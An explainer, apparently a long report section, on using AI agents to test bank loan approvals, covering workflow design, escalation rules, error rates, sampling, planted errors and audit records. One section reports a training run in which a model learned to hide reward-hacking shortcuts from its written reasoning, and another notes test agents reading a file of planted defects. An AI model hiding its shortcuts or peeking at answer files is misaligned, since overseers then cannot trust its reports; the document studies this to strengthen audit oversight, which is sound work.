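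StackAI has also published an account of an unnamed regional bank that built a workflow of this kind with the company's help. The bank handles around 10,000 loan transactions a year. Its auditors used to test a handful each quarter. Each loan took two to three hours because its documents could run to hundreds of pages. To show that a control had worked, an auditor had to find a single detail, such as a marital status on page 173, and put a tick mark next to it. A second person then checked the working papers.

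The workflow reads the bank's audit programme, an Excel file, and identifies which details it needs from the loan documents. Several agents extract those details and record the field and page where they found each one. The workflow then places tick marks on the documents and fills in the worksheet, which goes to a human reviewer.

The marks should save reviewers a lot of searching through PDFs. They show where the software found a value, but not whether a later page changed it. On loan 7904, a tick next to the 2 May signature on page 22 would be accurate, but it would not direct the reviewer to page 88.

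The account is much vaguer about results. StackAI puts the new time per loan at "a fraction" of the old one and gives no error rate. It says that coverage "can scale" to a hundred loans, five hundred or all of them, but doesn't say how many the bank has tested. The savings estimate comes from what the company calls an illustrative model, which gives about a thousand hours a year, worth roughly $86,000 at around $80 an hour. At two to three hours per loan, that is enough time to test some 360 to 540 loans by hand. If "a handful" means five a quarter, the auditors were spending at most 60 hours a year on loan testing, so most of the thousand hours is not time they were already spending. The benefit would be useful wider testing at little extra cost, but it would not free an auditor for other work.

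Unlike the published accounts of BNY's digital employees, StackAI's account describes a bank's internal auditors using agents on a real audit procedure. But StackAI is the seller, and its account is hard to check because the bank is unnamed.

### Fixed workflows and agents that plan

An audit department can have a programmer set the order of the steps and use a model only for some of them, or it can give an agent the goal and the tools and let it choose the steps. Microsoft's *SOX Change Management Testing Agent* mostly uses the first approach, although Microsoft calls its two components agents. It tests whether changes to a company's software had the required approvals, for audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. One component extracts the tester's name, the approver's name and the dates from each change request, puts them in a standard table and fills in pass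 or fail by rule. The other marks the source documents.

In a workflow like this, every item goes through the same steps. If the model reads the same values from a document twice, the rule will give the same result both times. When a result is wrong, the auditor can check the extracted values to see whether the model misread the document or the rule is at fault. The auditor can also accurately describe the test for all 10,000 loans in one paragraph of the working paper.

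A fixed workflow can only handle cases that someone anticipated. Suppose the approval page in a loan file refers to a master agreement in another customer's file. The workflow has no step for that, so it returns "cannot determine" or, if it was carelessly programmed, raises an exception. An agent that plans its own steps could follow the reference, open the agreement and find the signature. In a portfolio with many irregular files, it might resolve many loans that would otherwise go to an auditor.

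The agent may not follow the reference every time. The same loan could pass on Monday and be marked "cannot determine" on Tuesday. Within a single run, the agent may also test two similar loans differently, searching three places for one loan's approval and only one place for the other's. The number of exceptions then depends partly on how thoroughly the agent searched.

This also complicates reperformance. With a full log and a frozen copy of the data, a second auditor can replay the agent's tool calls, confirm that they lead to the recorded documents, and see whether the evidence supports the row. To find out whether the result depended on the route the agent took, the auditor has to run the agent again from the start, preferably several times, and compare the results.

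Fixing the order of the steps does not remove all variation. Xi tested a memo procedure with a fixed order, first retrieving documents and then writing. The wording of the model's tool inputs still differed between runs when nothing had changed. In three pairs of runs, the model searched three times in one run and once or twice in the other, which Xi attributes to ordinary variation in the model. The approvals, the set of tools and the structured inputs stayed the same.

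The model that never finished the memo completed all five runs of a simpler coding procedure. Xi first suspected the model itself, then its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. A follow-up experiment with eight runs per condition found no clear effect of either, and the cause remains unknown. Setting the temperature to zero is a common way to make a model's output more consistent, but three of the five models Xi used did not allow it.

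A fixed workflow is the better starting point for the loan test because there are many files, most are alike, and the auditors want to say the same thing about each of them. A planning agent could then take only the 90 loans that need individual attention, with its results marked as coming from a different test. Before the run, the auditors might also let the agent explore 50 files, then write the fixed steps based on the kinds of approval it finds.

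### Changing the agent without changing the test

Once the loan test works, people will want to adjust the agent, perhaps to shorten its replies or make it more polite to branch managers. In an agent built on a language model, these style instructions and the definition of "signed" are both plain text that the model processes together. Software cannot reliably tell an edit that affects only the tone from one that affects the results. A bank would therefore have to recheck the agent after every edit or risk losing track of which wording had produced which results.

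Xi proposes splitting a digital employee into two parts governed by different rules, a design called Persona-Execution Separation. Colleagues chat with the front part, which holds the persona, meaning the agent's tone, self-presentation and general instructions. Staff can edit the persona freely. The back part has no persona. It carries out written procedures, each with a version number, and logs every action.

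The front part starts a procedure by sending a work order that identifies the procedure, and has no editable copy of the steps. Software checks the order's format and whether the task needs a person's approval. Progress reports come back to the chat. Client records and figures stay in the back part, except for some text that can leave after software masks sensitive details. Both parts share one employee identity, which the log entries refer to. Staff cannot freely edit the digital employee's name, role or list of procedures it may start.

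In the loan test, an auditor could make the agent more talkative at any time, but someone would have to issue a new version of the procedure to make it accept clicks as signatures. The working paper would then show which version the agent had used to test each loan.

Xi developed the design on a platform for financial institutions that was in development and pilot use at one firm. The platform's digital employees prepare regulatory filings, analyse documents on possible investments and draft memos for investment committees. Xi does not list internal audit among their jobs, so this evidence comes from other financial work.

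To test the separation, Xi edited the persona in five ways, from a small change of tone to an instruction to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log. With all five models, none of the edits forced anyone to recheck or reapprove the work in the back part. This was expected, because the persona cannot affect that part. Xi presents the test as a check that the mechanism is in place, and did not measure whether the design costs less than keeping everything together.

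A separate experiment with coding agents shows more clearly why it matters to keep the persona out of the procedure. The steps stayed the same in all 25 runs when the two were separate, but changed in all 25 when Xi connected them and put an instruction to skip a test into the persona. An older build of the financial platform had also kept the persona out of its procedures, but only because nobody had connected them, and no written rule prevented a developer from doing so later.

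The extra checks took less than 0.2% of the running time, not counting the wait for human approval. At first, two simultaneous submissions of the same approval could both go through, but Xi found the fault and the platform's developers fixed it.

The design is most useful when many people share an agent and keep editing it. If an audit department has one agent for one test, and nobody chats with it, the department could get most of the benefit by numbering each version of the agent's instructions and requiring approval for changes.

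Neither arrangement keeps the model the same. On 10 September 2026, the provider of one of Xi's models retired it and began sending requests for it to its successor, with no signal to the customer. A test repeated under the old name would therefore have run on a different model. Xi recommends recording the identifier of the model that actually answered each request, along with the version of the persona. In at least one of Xi's tests, that identifier differed from the name in the settings.

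## What an agent reports, and to whom

When the imaginary bank's agent has finished with the 10,000 loans, its working paper lists 9,610 passes, 140 exceptions and 250 loans it could not classify. If a vendor says that the agent "reports the results", that could mean anything from filling in one row of the table to telling the board that business lending is under control. The amount of judgement involved has little to do with the length of the text, since an opinion on a whole system of controls may take up only one sentence.

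### From a test result to an opinion

The smallest thing an agent reports is a test result, such as "exception" for loan 3377, which the bank paid out on 2 June, two days before an officer approved it. Normally a junior auditor produces this result by applying a written rule to one file, and a senior auditor reviews it. The work includes deciding whether a page counts as an approval. The bank loses little by letting an agent issue these results alone if each one quotes its evidence and the department measures how often they are wrong. It does lose whatever a person would have noticed while looking for something else. An auditor who reads 60 files might see that the same valuer priced every building in them. The agent wouldn't report this, because its instructions don't mention valuers and the working paper has no column for them.

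A list of exceptions identifies which loans in the whole set broke the rule. The auditor in charge normally finalizes it after the lending department has had a chance to produce missing documents. If the agent sent its list straight to the audit committee, it would wrongly accuse some officers of breaking the rule, because their approvals exist on paper but nobody scanned them. The list would also give a false idea of scale because it leaves out the 250 unclassified loans. The exception rate is 1.4% if only the 140 listed loans out of 10,000 are counted, but it would be 3.9% if all the unclassified loans turned out to be exceptions too.

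To propose a finding with a severity rating, an agent has to identify the cause of the weakness and judge how much it matters. Suppose the bank paid out 95 of the 140 loans in the first three days of June. The agent could spot the cluster and draft a high-severity finding that staff had ignored the rule. The auditor in charge then calls the branches and learns that the approval system was down on those days, so senior officers approved the loans by telephone, as the emergency procedure allows, and signed the forms afterwards. The finding is now that the emergency procedure leaves no record at the time of payout, and that the payment system releases money without one. This is a different weakness, which a different manager has to fix. The agent could not have found the telephone calls in the files because nobody had written them down.

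The auditor in charge usually proposes the rating, and the chief audit executive or a deputy confirms it. Managers often dispute ratings, since a high one brings a short deadline and the board's attention. Whoever set the rating then has to defend it or concede that it was wrong. A language model can produce equally decent defences of "high" and "low" on request, so its argument is little evidence of which rating is right. If the agent issued the finding alone, the bank would lose both the enquiry into the cause and a person whom good reasons could persuade.

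The chief audit executive normally gives the overall opinion, such as "Controls over business lending are effective," drawing on several audits and on things no test covers, such as the resignation of half the credit department last month. The agent's pass rate of 96% is not enough to support that opinion, because the failures might include the largest loan of the year, or the loan officers' approval limits might be so high that the control never stops anyone. An agent could easily write the opinion, but the board would then have no one to question about the reasoning behind it. The opinion is useful mainly because someone has weighed the evidence and can explain how it led to the conclusion.

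A reasonable division is for the agent to issue test results itself and draft lists and findings for an auditor to finalize, while the chief audit executive gives the opinion.

### The manager and the audit committee

A digital employee reports to the manager who assigns and checks its work, while internal audit reports to the audit committee. If the agent's manager is an auditor, that manager answers to the chief audit executive, who answers to the committee. If the manager works in another department, the agent is outside this reporting line. That could happen by default in a bank that followed the ICBC white paper and let business departments lead the building of digital employees. For example, an agent that tested loan approvals could end up reporting to someone in the lending department, whose work it was testing.

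The reporting lines can also conflict inside the audit department. Suppose eight of the exceptions involve approvals by the head of business lending, and the agent's manager gave the same control a clean result last year. The manager would rather not pass this on, and can avoid doing so without deleting anything. The manager can widen the definition of "signed" to include emails, which may even be defensible, then rerun the test overnight and file the second working paper, in which the eight exceptions have become passes.

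A junior auditor told to repeat a test would remember the first result and could take it to the chief audit executive. An AI agent can send its output only where its tools allow, and it starts the second run with no record of the first unless someone has stored it.

Giving the agent a direct line to the audit committee would be a poor remedy. The committee would receive false alarms it has no staff to investigate, and text planted in a loan file might trigger a message. It is safer for ordinary software around the agent to apply a fixed escalation rule. The rule that would settle this case is that a manager may overrule a result but may not remove it. In practice:

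- The department registers every run before it starts, and keeps the working paper where the agent's manager can read it but not alter it.
- A manager who changes a result, or repeats a test under new instructions, records the reason. Both versions stay on file.
- Some exceptions go to the chief audit executive at the same time as to the manager. These include loans above a set amount, approvals by senior managers, and any exception that a second run has turned into a pass.
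- If an exception involves someone on that route, the notice goes to the next person up. If it involves the chief audit executive, it goes to the chair of the audit committee.

The chief audit executive should set the thresholds with the committee's agreement, because a manager who could change them could also switch off the notices. The software only has to compare names, amounts and versions, so the model doesn't need to recognise an awkward result. But the rule catches only what those fields contain. If the eight loans each looked minor and mattered only as a pattern, the manager could still keep quiet about the pattern, and another auditor would have to notice it.

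### An agent's account of its own work

The working paper might end with the sentence "I searched the approval forms and committee minutes in all 10,000 files." The model generates this sentence the same way it generates the rest of its text, and working papers often end with one like it. The sentence may well be true, but like a spreadsheet from the lending department, it is evidence supplied by the party whose work is in question.

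The software that runs the agent's tools, rather than the agent itself, writes the system log. Each entry records the time of a call, its inputs and what came back. As long as the agent cannot write to the log, it cannot create an entry without making the call. If the log shows that 9,940 files opened and 60 did not, the sentence about all 10,000 is false. The log can also show that page 88 of loan 7904, which contains the amendment, reached the model, but not whether the amendment affected the result.

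Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer who treats this text as a record of how the model reached its answer may be misled. In a training run at Google that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the model came to mention its shortcuts less often. These shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking, are ways of scoring well in training without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

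Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run. Over its course, features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Over the same period, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only those words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

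Training makes whatever scores well more likely, so if reasoning that mentions a shortcut scores worse, the model can learn to leave out the mention without any intent to deceive. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages don't show how often an agent in a bank would leave something out.

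A bank that only writes instructions for an agent isn't training the model, but it can create a similar pressure by trying several versions and keeping the one whose working papers look cleanest. A version that reports "pages 40 to 52 did not load" then loses to one that skips the same pages without saying so. The bank should never count such admissions against an agent. The department can also have a script compare the agent's claims with the log, at least for simple matters such as how many files it opened.

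Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not exist yet. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model's reasoning shows everything that affected its answer.

### Errors that get as far as the board

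*84% of execs trust AI is accurate, but 26% also say errors* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that 84% of surveyed executives trusted AI to be accurate, while 26% said internal audit had found AI errors that had already reached the board or an outside audience. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) adds regulators and the public to those recipients, and notes that most organisations have a policy on AI but far fewer test whether it works. The 26% may therefore be too low, since a company whose auditors never looked for errors would have none to report. Executives lose trust in AI output after auditors find mistakes in it, according to the headline of Hodge (2026), *Execs distrust AI outputs after internal audit flags errors*.

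These reports cover organisations in general and all kinds of AI output, so they give no error rate for audit agents in banks. But they show internal audit catching errors that everyone before it had missed. If the error is in internal audit's own report, no later department in the bank is responsible for catching it. The bank's supervisor or an external reviewer might find it, possibly a year later. Until then, the audit committee has only the report and whatever records support it.

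### What makes a record usable

The most detailed evidence on such records comes from audits of AI systems rather than banks. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students on a US university course to find failures in an AI shopping assistant, for example by getting it to recommend food supplements in place of medicine. Most had never done this kind of testing. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, and about half had the help first. One agent suggested messages to send to the shopping assistant, another flagged possible failures in its replies, and the third drafted the report.

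With the agents, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% of attempts. Students also tried a wider range of tactics, averaging 3.3 each instead of 2.5, although the class as a whole had covered every tactic without help. But the students decided what counted as a success while looking at the agent's assessment, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in their judgement, as Park and colleagues acknowledge.

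The records from the assisted sessions contained a lot of the software's judgement under the students' names. The second agent flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. In 264 of those, the student entered the same type of failure as the agent, and in 222 the same severity. Students rated 43% of exchanges "high" or "critical" with help and 14% without it. The median report grew from 16 words to 52, and students submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

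Counting the failure types in the records gives about five times as many problems as counting the successful attempts. The students treated only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful, but at least 213 of the others were still labelled with a type of agent failure.

Professional auditors with a reputation to protect would probably edit more than students in a short class exercise. Even so, if reports grew longer and ratings rose after a bank introduced an agent, the audit committee could not tell from the reports alone whether lending had got worse. Nor could it tell from a person's name on a report how much of the rating came from that person.

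Park and colleagues then interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online commerce, for about an hour each. The four tried the tool and worked through records from the student sessions. They wanted to see what the audit had covered, including failed attacks, because the number of successful attacks means little without the number tried. They also wanted to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair. They had questions about the auditing agents too, such as when someone had last updated the tactics and why an agent had suggested a particular message. One said that the job was now "to manage the red teaming agents", which attack a system to find its faults.

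The people interviewed disagreed about what to read first. One began with the most common type of failure and another with the most severe. A third began with privacy, fairness and breaches of policy, because the team would escalate even rare cases. A single ranking would have served some of them badly, so readers need access to the items behind it. Four interviews are too few to show how common each preference is, but most of the requests would make as much sense in a bank.

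The record of the loan audit should state that 10,000 loans were tested, 140 were exceptions and 250 were left unclassified. When the agent and the auditor disagree, it should keep both judgements, as the students' tool did when a student and an agent differed. The file for loan 7904, for example, should show the agent's "cannot determine" next to the auditor's "exception". Park and colleagues recommend recording which parts an agent wrote, what the auditor accepted or changed, and which versions of the agents produced the result.

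The agent's model version matters most at follow-up. Suppose the lending department repairs the control and the next test finds 20 exceptions instead of 140. The repair may have worked, or a newer model may be accepting more documents as approvals. If the auditors run the new version on an unchanged copy of last year's files and it still finds about 140, the model change is a less likely explanation for the drop.

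### What the audited staff see

The officer who approved loan 3377 also has an interest in the report, as does everyone else whose files the agent has read. *The Impact of Intelligent Auditing on Employee Behavior in Commercial Banks* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, reports a survey of 717 frontline staff and managers at Chinese commercial banks. The thesis uses "intelligent auditing" to mean systems that collect data as business happens, cover whole populations instead of samples, and issue warnings. These systems are used for internal audit in banks, but the category is broader than agents built on language models.

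In the questionnaire, respondents reported how much of their work such auditing covered, how transparent its algorithms were, and how they felt and behaved. Wider coverage was associated with more insecurity and defensiveness and, through these feelings, with closer compliance with the rules and less initiative, such as fewer unprompted improvements to a process. Transparency weakened the link between coverage and both feelings, although he had asked whether it might reduce insecurity but make people more defensive.

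A survey of this kind is weak evidence that auditing caused the employees' reactions, because respondents described both in the same questionnaire. Anxiety may have made some employees notice the auditing more. Compliance was also self-reported, and an audit department would not accept that as proof that employees follow the rules.

Still, the loss of initiative should worry auditors, who depend on staff volunteering information. Auditors learned about the telephone approvals in June because someone in a branch explained them. A branch that had just received an automatic notice of 95 violations might have answered only the questions it was asked. It would help to tell staff in advance what rule the agent applies, show them the page each exception is based on, and name an auditor who can correct the exception before the report is final.

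He also suggests letting audited departments use some of the audit models themselves to catch problems earlier. That could prevent many late approvals, but the auditors would then need another way to test whether the department's checks worked. He warns, too, that too much transparency could weaken the audit. Lending staff can safely know that an approval must come before payout. But if they also knew that only loans above €500,000 triggered a notice to the chief audit executive, someone with something to hide could split a large loan in two to avoid the notice.

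## How to check that an agent's audit results are right

The agent can mark a loan as an exception when it followed the rule (a false exception) or pass a loan that broke the rule (a missed exception). The officer who approved the loan will probably object to a false exception, but nobody objects to a missed one. The two mistakes need different checks because people read the short list of exceptions, while most of the thousands of passes go unread.

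### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent must mark each of the 10,000 loans as a pass or an exception, with no "cannot determine" option. Suppose 100 of the loans broke the rule, and the agent catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900.

| | Agent flags | Agent passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 95 | 5 | 100 |
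| Sound | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The agent is right about 9,797 loans, an accuracy of 98%, but a program that passed every loan without checking any would be 99% accurate. Only 95 of the agent's 293 flags, or 32%, are correct, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

That share is low mainly because exceptions are rare. If 1,000 loans had broken the rule, the same agent would produce 950 true flags and 180 false ones, and 84% of its flags would be correct. A vendor's figure for correct flags therefore means little to a bank whose exceptions are rarer than those in the vendor's test. More useful measures are the share of true exceptions the agent catches and the share of sound loans it flags. A bank that allows "cannot determine" as an answer also needs to know how often the agent uses it, since an agent that gave that answer for half the loans could make very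 few errors of either kind.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be. Panda tested 14 language models on 105 sets of company accounts, 62 of which contained a planted error. Seven models flagged every set, including the 43 clean ones, and still scored 59% accuracy because 59% of the sets contained an error. A rule-based checker scored 71% with no false alarms, but missed about half of the errors.

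The instructions partly caused the false alarms. They listed sums that should add up, but the simplified accounts left out some of the items. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The arithmetic was right, but other assets made up the difference. An audit agent could make the same mistake with a loan file if the bank keeps one of the file's annexes elsewhere.

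The number of false findings worth tolerating depends on the cost of a false finding and the cost of a missed defect. In tests with invented Brazilian tax filings, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026, *Priced, not passed*) based the cost of a missed defect on the legal fine and the chance of a tax audit, and priced a false finding at R$250 of professional time. Adding an agent to a strong set of fixed rules produced 9 more true findings and 123 more false ones. The combination was slightly cheaper on average than the rules alone, though the difference could be due to chance, and it cost more for 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed. Its average advantage would disappear if a false finding cost more than about R$581. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory.

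The imaginary bank could do a similar calculation. If an auditor needs half an hour to clear a false flag, clearing all 198 takes about 100 hours, which may be worth spending to find 95 real exceptions.

### What current models score

There seems to be no public measurement of either error rate for an agent on a bank's own loan files. The nearest evidence comes from audits of company accounts. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks, with eight attempts per model at each task. The models received the documents of invented companies and blank working papers to complete. One task was to trace recorded sales to orders, invoices and shipping records. A working paper passed only if it met every applicable check, about ten on average. The checks were based on reference answers that licensed auditors had prepared or reviewed.

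The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of its attempts and met 96% of the individual checks. These figures are consistent, because a model with a 96% chance of meeting each of ten independent checks would meet all ten only about two times in three. The weakest model passed 28% of its attempts.

The type of work mattered more than the model. Averaged across models, the pass rate was 95% for checking that a list of journal entries was complete, but 8% for revenue and 4% for accounts receivable. An overall score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular procedure.

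Auditors who examined the failures found four recurring kinds:

- The agent changed one part of a working paper without following the effect through to the rest, such as the column totals.
- It looked only at the most obvious document and reported that details were missing, when a fuller record had them.
- It relied on the client's own report of cash received when it should have used the bank statement.
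- It filled in the working paper with whatever was available, even when the information the procedure required was missing.

In the loan test, the last kind would be a verdict on loan 6150, whose signature date is illegible. The bank should specifically check that its agent returns "cannot determine" for such files.

These results are limited evidence about banks because the companies are synthetic, the work is external audit, and several employees of Modus, an audit software firm, co-wrote the research paper. The checks cover only selected parts of each working paper, so a working paper that passes may still contain errors.

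Scores are much lower in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), which covers bookkeeping tasks chosen to be hard and leaves out audit. The best of nine slightly older models met 56% of the criteria, and none got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Most of 74 failures by the top three models were mistakes in reasoning about documents the model had already found. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 of restricted money. An audit agent would make the same kind of mistake if it accepted the wrong memo as a loan approval.

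Two other tests had similar results. In *FinBalance* (2026), the best of six models got 46% of balance sheets exactly right. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested models on real cases of fraudulent reporting, and they struggled to combine the figures with management's explanation of them and the way the fraud worked.

Human auditors make mistakes too, but there is limited data for comparing their accuracy with that of agents. Huang and colleagues give no overall accuracy for their auditors, because too few completed the tasks and their experience varied. They do estimate that the auditors needed between two and twelve hours for a working paper that agents typically finished in about ten minutes.

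In older experiments on how well people review each other's work, researchers planted errors in working papers, and reviewers rarely found more than half of them. Junior auditors were better at finding mechanical errors, and senior auditors were better at finding conceptual ones. A junior and a senior working as a pair did better than two auditors of the same rank.

Agents did a similar task in FinancialAuditBench, correcting working papers that other models had completed. The share of papers that passed rose from 29% to 62% after Claude Opus 5.5 corrected them. The net gain equals just under half of the faulty papers, although some papers scored lower after review. This result can't be compared directly with the human figure, even though the two look close, because the human figure counts individual errors found rather than whole papers put right. A bank needs to measure its agent's performance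 on the bank's own files, and should not assume that the auditor checking the agent is always right.

### Sampling the loans that passed

False exceptions are easy to count because someone can review all 293 flags. Any missed exceptions are among the 9,707 passes. Suppose the auditors draw 300 of those passes at random, test them by hand and find no errors. If a share $r$ of the passes were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about $(1-r)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is about 1%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the passes are wrong.

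This is less reassuring than it sounds. One per cent of 9,707 is 97 loans, and the agent caught only 95 true exceptions, so the sample cannot rule out that it missed about half of them. The agent actually missed 5, and the chance that the sample includes at least one of these is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{300}{9707}\right)^{5} \approx 0.15$$

To raise that chance to 95%, the auditors would have to test almost 4,400 loans. StackAI's unnamed bank needed two to three hours to test each loan manually, and at that rate even 300 loans would take 600 to 900 hours.

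If the sample contains one wrong pass, the natural estimate is about 32 missed exceptions in total, but the 95% range runs from one to around 180, so the auditors still wouldn't know whether the agent misses a few exceptions or many.

The auditors can do better by sampling where the agent is most likely to fail, such as on poor scans, amended approvals, or loans close to the officer's limit. Suppose all 5 missed loans are among 600 passed loans with amended approvals. A random sample of 300 of those 600 would have a 97% chance of including at least one missed loan. But finding no errors in that sample would be almost no evidence about the other 9,107 passes, so the auditors still need a random sample of those.

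All of this assumes that the person testing the sample recognises every error in it. If the tester would spot only half, the 1% limit becomes 2%. The PCAOB, the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, classes this problem as part of "nonsampling risk" in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor can examine every item in a population and still miss an error in the documents.

### Planting known errors

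Auditors can also measure how many exceptions the agent misses by creating some themselves. They copy 100 sound loan files and alter each copy so that it breaks the rule. They might move the signature date to after the payout, replace the approver with someone whose limit is too low, or remove the approval. Then they mix the copies in with the other files and run the test.

If the agent catches all 100 planted exceptions, its miss rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because an agent that missed 3% of exceptions would catch all 100 only about one time in twenty. Auditors learn much more about misses from this test than from checking 300 random passes, since every planted file is an exception. If the agent missed 5 of the 100, they could estimate the true miss rate at between about 2% and 11% and look for what the 5 files had in common.

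These figures hold only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Some of Panda's were too easy to find because Panda changed figures by a set percentage, which could leave $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors before Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest, but only 79% afterwards. A planted error in a loan file can also be too easy to find. If the auditors change the date on the approval form but not in the committee minutes, the agent may notice that the two dates conflict, which they would not if the approval had really been late.

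Choosing which errors to plant is also hard. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* notes that most earlier work studied errors that auditors had detected, and assumed that undetected errors were similar. A bank that takes all its planted errors from old findings makes the same assumption. The bank could also ask fraud investigators and experienced loan officers how they would get a bad loan past the auditors.

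The bank should keep its list of altered loans where the agent can't open it. In an early version of their test, Theodoro and Theodoro left the agents access to a file with information about the planted defects, and in most of the runs they later examined, the agent had read it. The bank should also plant errors only in copies of the records, and remove them from the results before anyone writes the report. Otherwise it may accuse an officer of a late approval that the auditors made up for the test.

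### Repeating the test in another way

Reperformance by a person works best if they start from the loan file and the written rule, without seeing the agent's answer. On loan 7904, a reviewer who opened only the page the agent relied on might miss the amendment. A person can also notice things the test did not cover. But people are slow, so they can repeat only a small part of the test.

A fixed script can repeat the agent's entire test with almost no extra work, provided the approval dates, amounts and limits are in a database. If the script takes its values from the agent's working paper instead, it can catch only faulty comparisons, because a date that the agent misread will be wrong in both tests.

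Scripts also fail on formats that nobody anticipated. Theodoro and Theodoro's rule for reading delivery dates from stamps did not recognise months written as words, so it missed all 15 defects that depended on such stamps. An agent found them all, though a better rule would have fixed the problem. The cheapest arrangement in their tests used a model only to transcribe scanned pages and left the checking to fixed rules. It cost less than combining rules with an agent for 54 of the 60 companies, and never cost more. This supports the imaginary bank's division of work, in which the model finds the dates and a script compares them.

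A bank can also feed a script's results back to the agent. In *FinBalance*, showing models how their balance sheets differed from a correctly calculated ledger raised the share they got exactly right by 30 to 33 percentage points, but it made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents.

A second agent can read scanned files and is much cheaper than a person. If each agent misses 5% of exceptions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$. If they fail on the same files, both will miss 5% and the second agent adds nothing. For two agents with the same miss rate $p$, and a correlation $\phi$ between their misses, the share that both miss is

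$$p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one statement followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which gives a rough idea of how large $\phi$ can be. With that correlation, if each agent missed 5% of exceptions, about 2.1% of exceptions would get past both agents, eight times the figure for independent agents.

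Adding more models to the vote helps little. All nine models in Kohli's study were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli calculates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. For human annotators, the equivalent was between four and six independent votes.

Other tests have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the 91% of the best single model. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that voting cannot help when every model gets a question wrong, and that the correlation between pairs of models can understate how common such questions are by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

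Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. None of these studies tested audit work, but they are a good reason to have a person repeat part of the test, even when two agents agree.

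Running the same agent again is an even weaker check. In FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44% of the tasks and failed all eight on 13%. If every attempt had an independent 69% chance of passing, the model would have passed all eight on about 5% of tasks and almost never failed all eight. Some tasks are hard for that model, so if one attempt fails, another tends to fail too.

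A second agent should therefore work differently from the first. It could use a model from another developer and look for reasons a loan should fail. It should also have a separate tool for turning scans into text, because if a shared tool drops page 88 of loan 7904, neither agent can see the amendment. The planted errors can then be used to test whether these differences help. If each agent misses 5 of the 100 errors, and 4 of those are the same for both, the second agent is adding very little.

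### What to store so that someone can repeat the test

For any AI tool in audit, banking.vision suggests asking whether it will produce the same result tomorrow. Willig and Schreyer make a similar point about the international standards for external audit. Because these require reliable evidence, they argue, an auditor who uses agents needs validated tools and a clear record of how each output came about. For the loan test, the bank would have to keep at least the following:

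| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that answered, and its settings |
| Instructions | The full text, including the definitions of "signed" and "paid out" |
| Data | A frozen copy of the loan list, approval limits and loan files |
| Tool calls | The version of each tool, every input and everything that came back |
| Pages relied on | The page image and the text that the model received from it |

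A model's settings can greatly affect its results. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much text the model works through before it answers. Its pass rate was 24% at the lowest level and 71% at the highest. That gap was larger than the one between the best and worst models in their main test, but a working paper that recorded only the model's name would not show which level was used. The page text given to the model also matters, because a scanning error can turn 4 June into 1 June before the text reaches the model. Without that text, nobody could tell whether the model or the scanning software had made the mistake.

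Storing only the final results would hide a lot of variation in how an agent reached them. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran each of two models three times on 100 invented compliance and data-quality cases. On average, 94 to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45 to 52% followed the most common path (the same tool calls with the same inputs and results). With three runs per case, the second figure would be 33% even if every run took a different path.

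In one of the cases, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in all three runs but worded a search differently. One run found no history, while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases. All three runs reached the same decision, so a reviewer who compared only decisions would have missed the difference.

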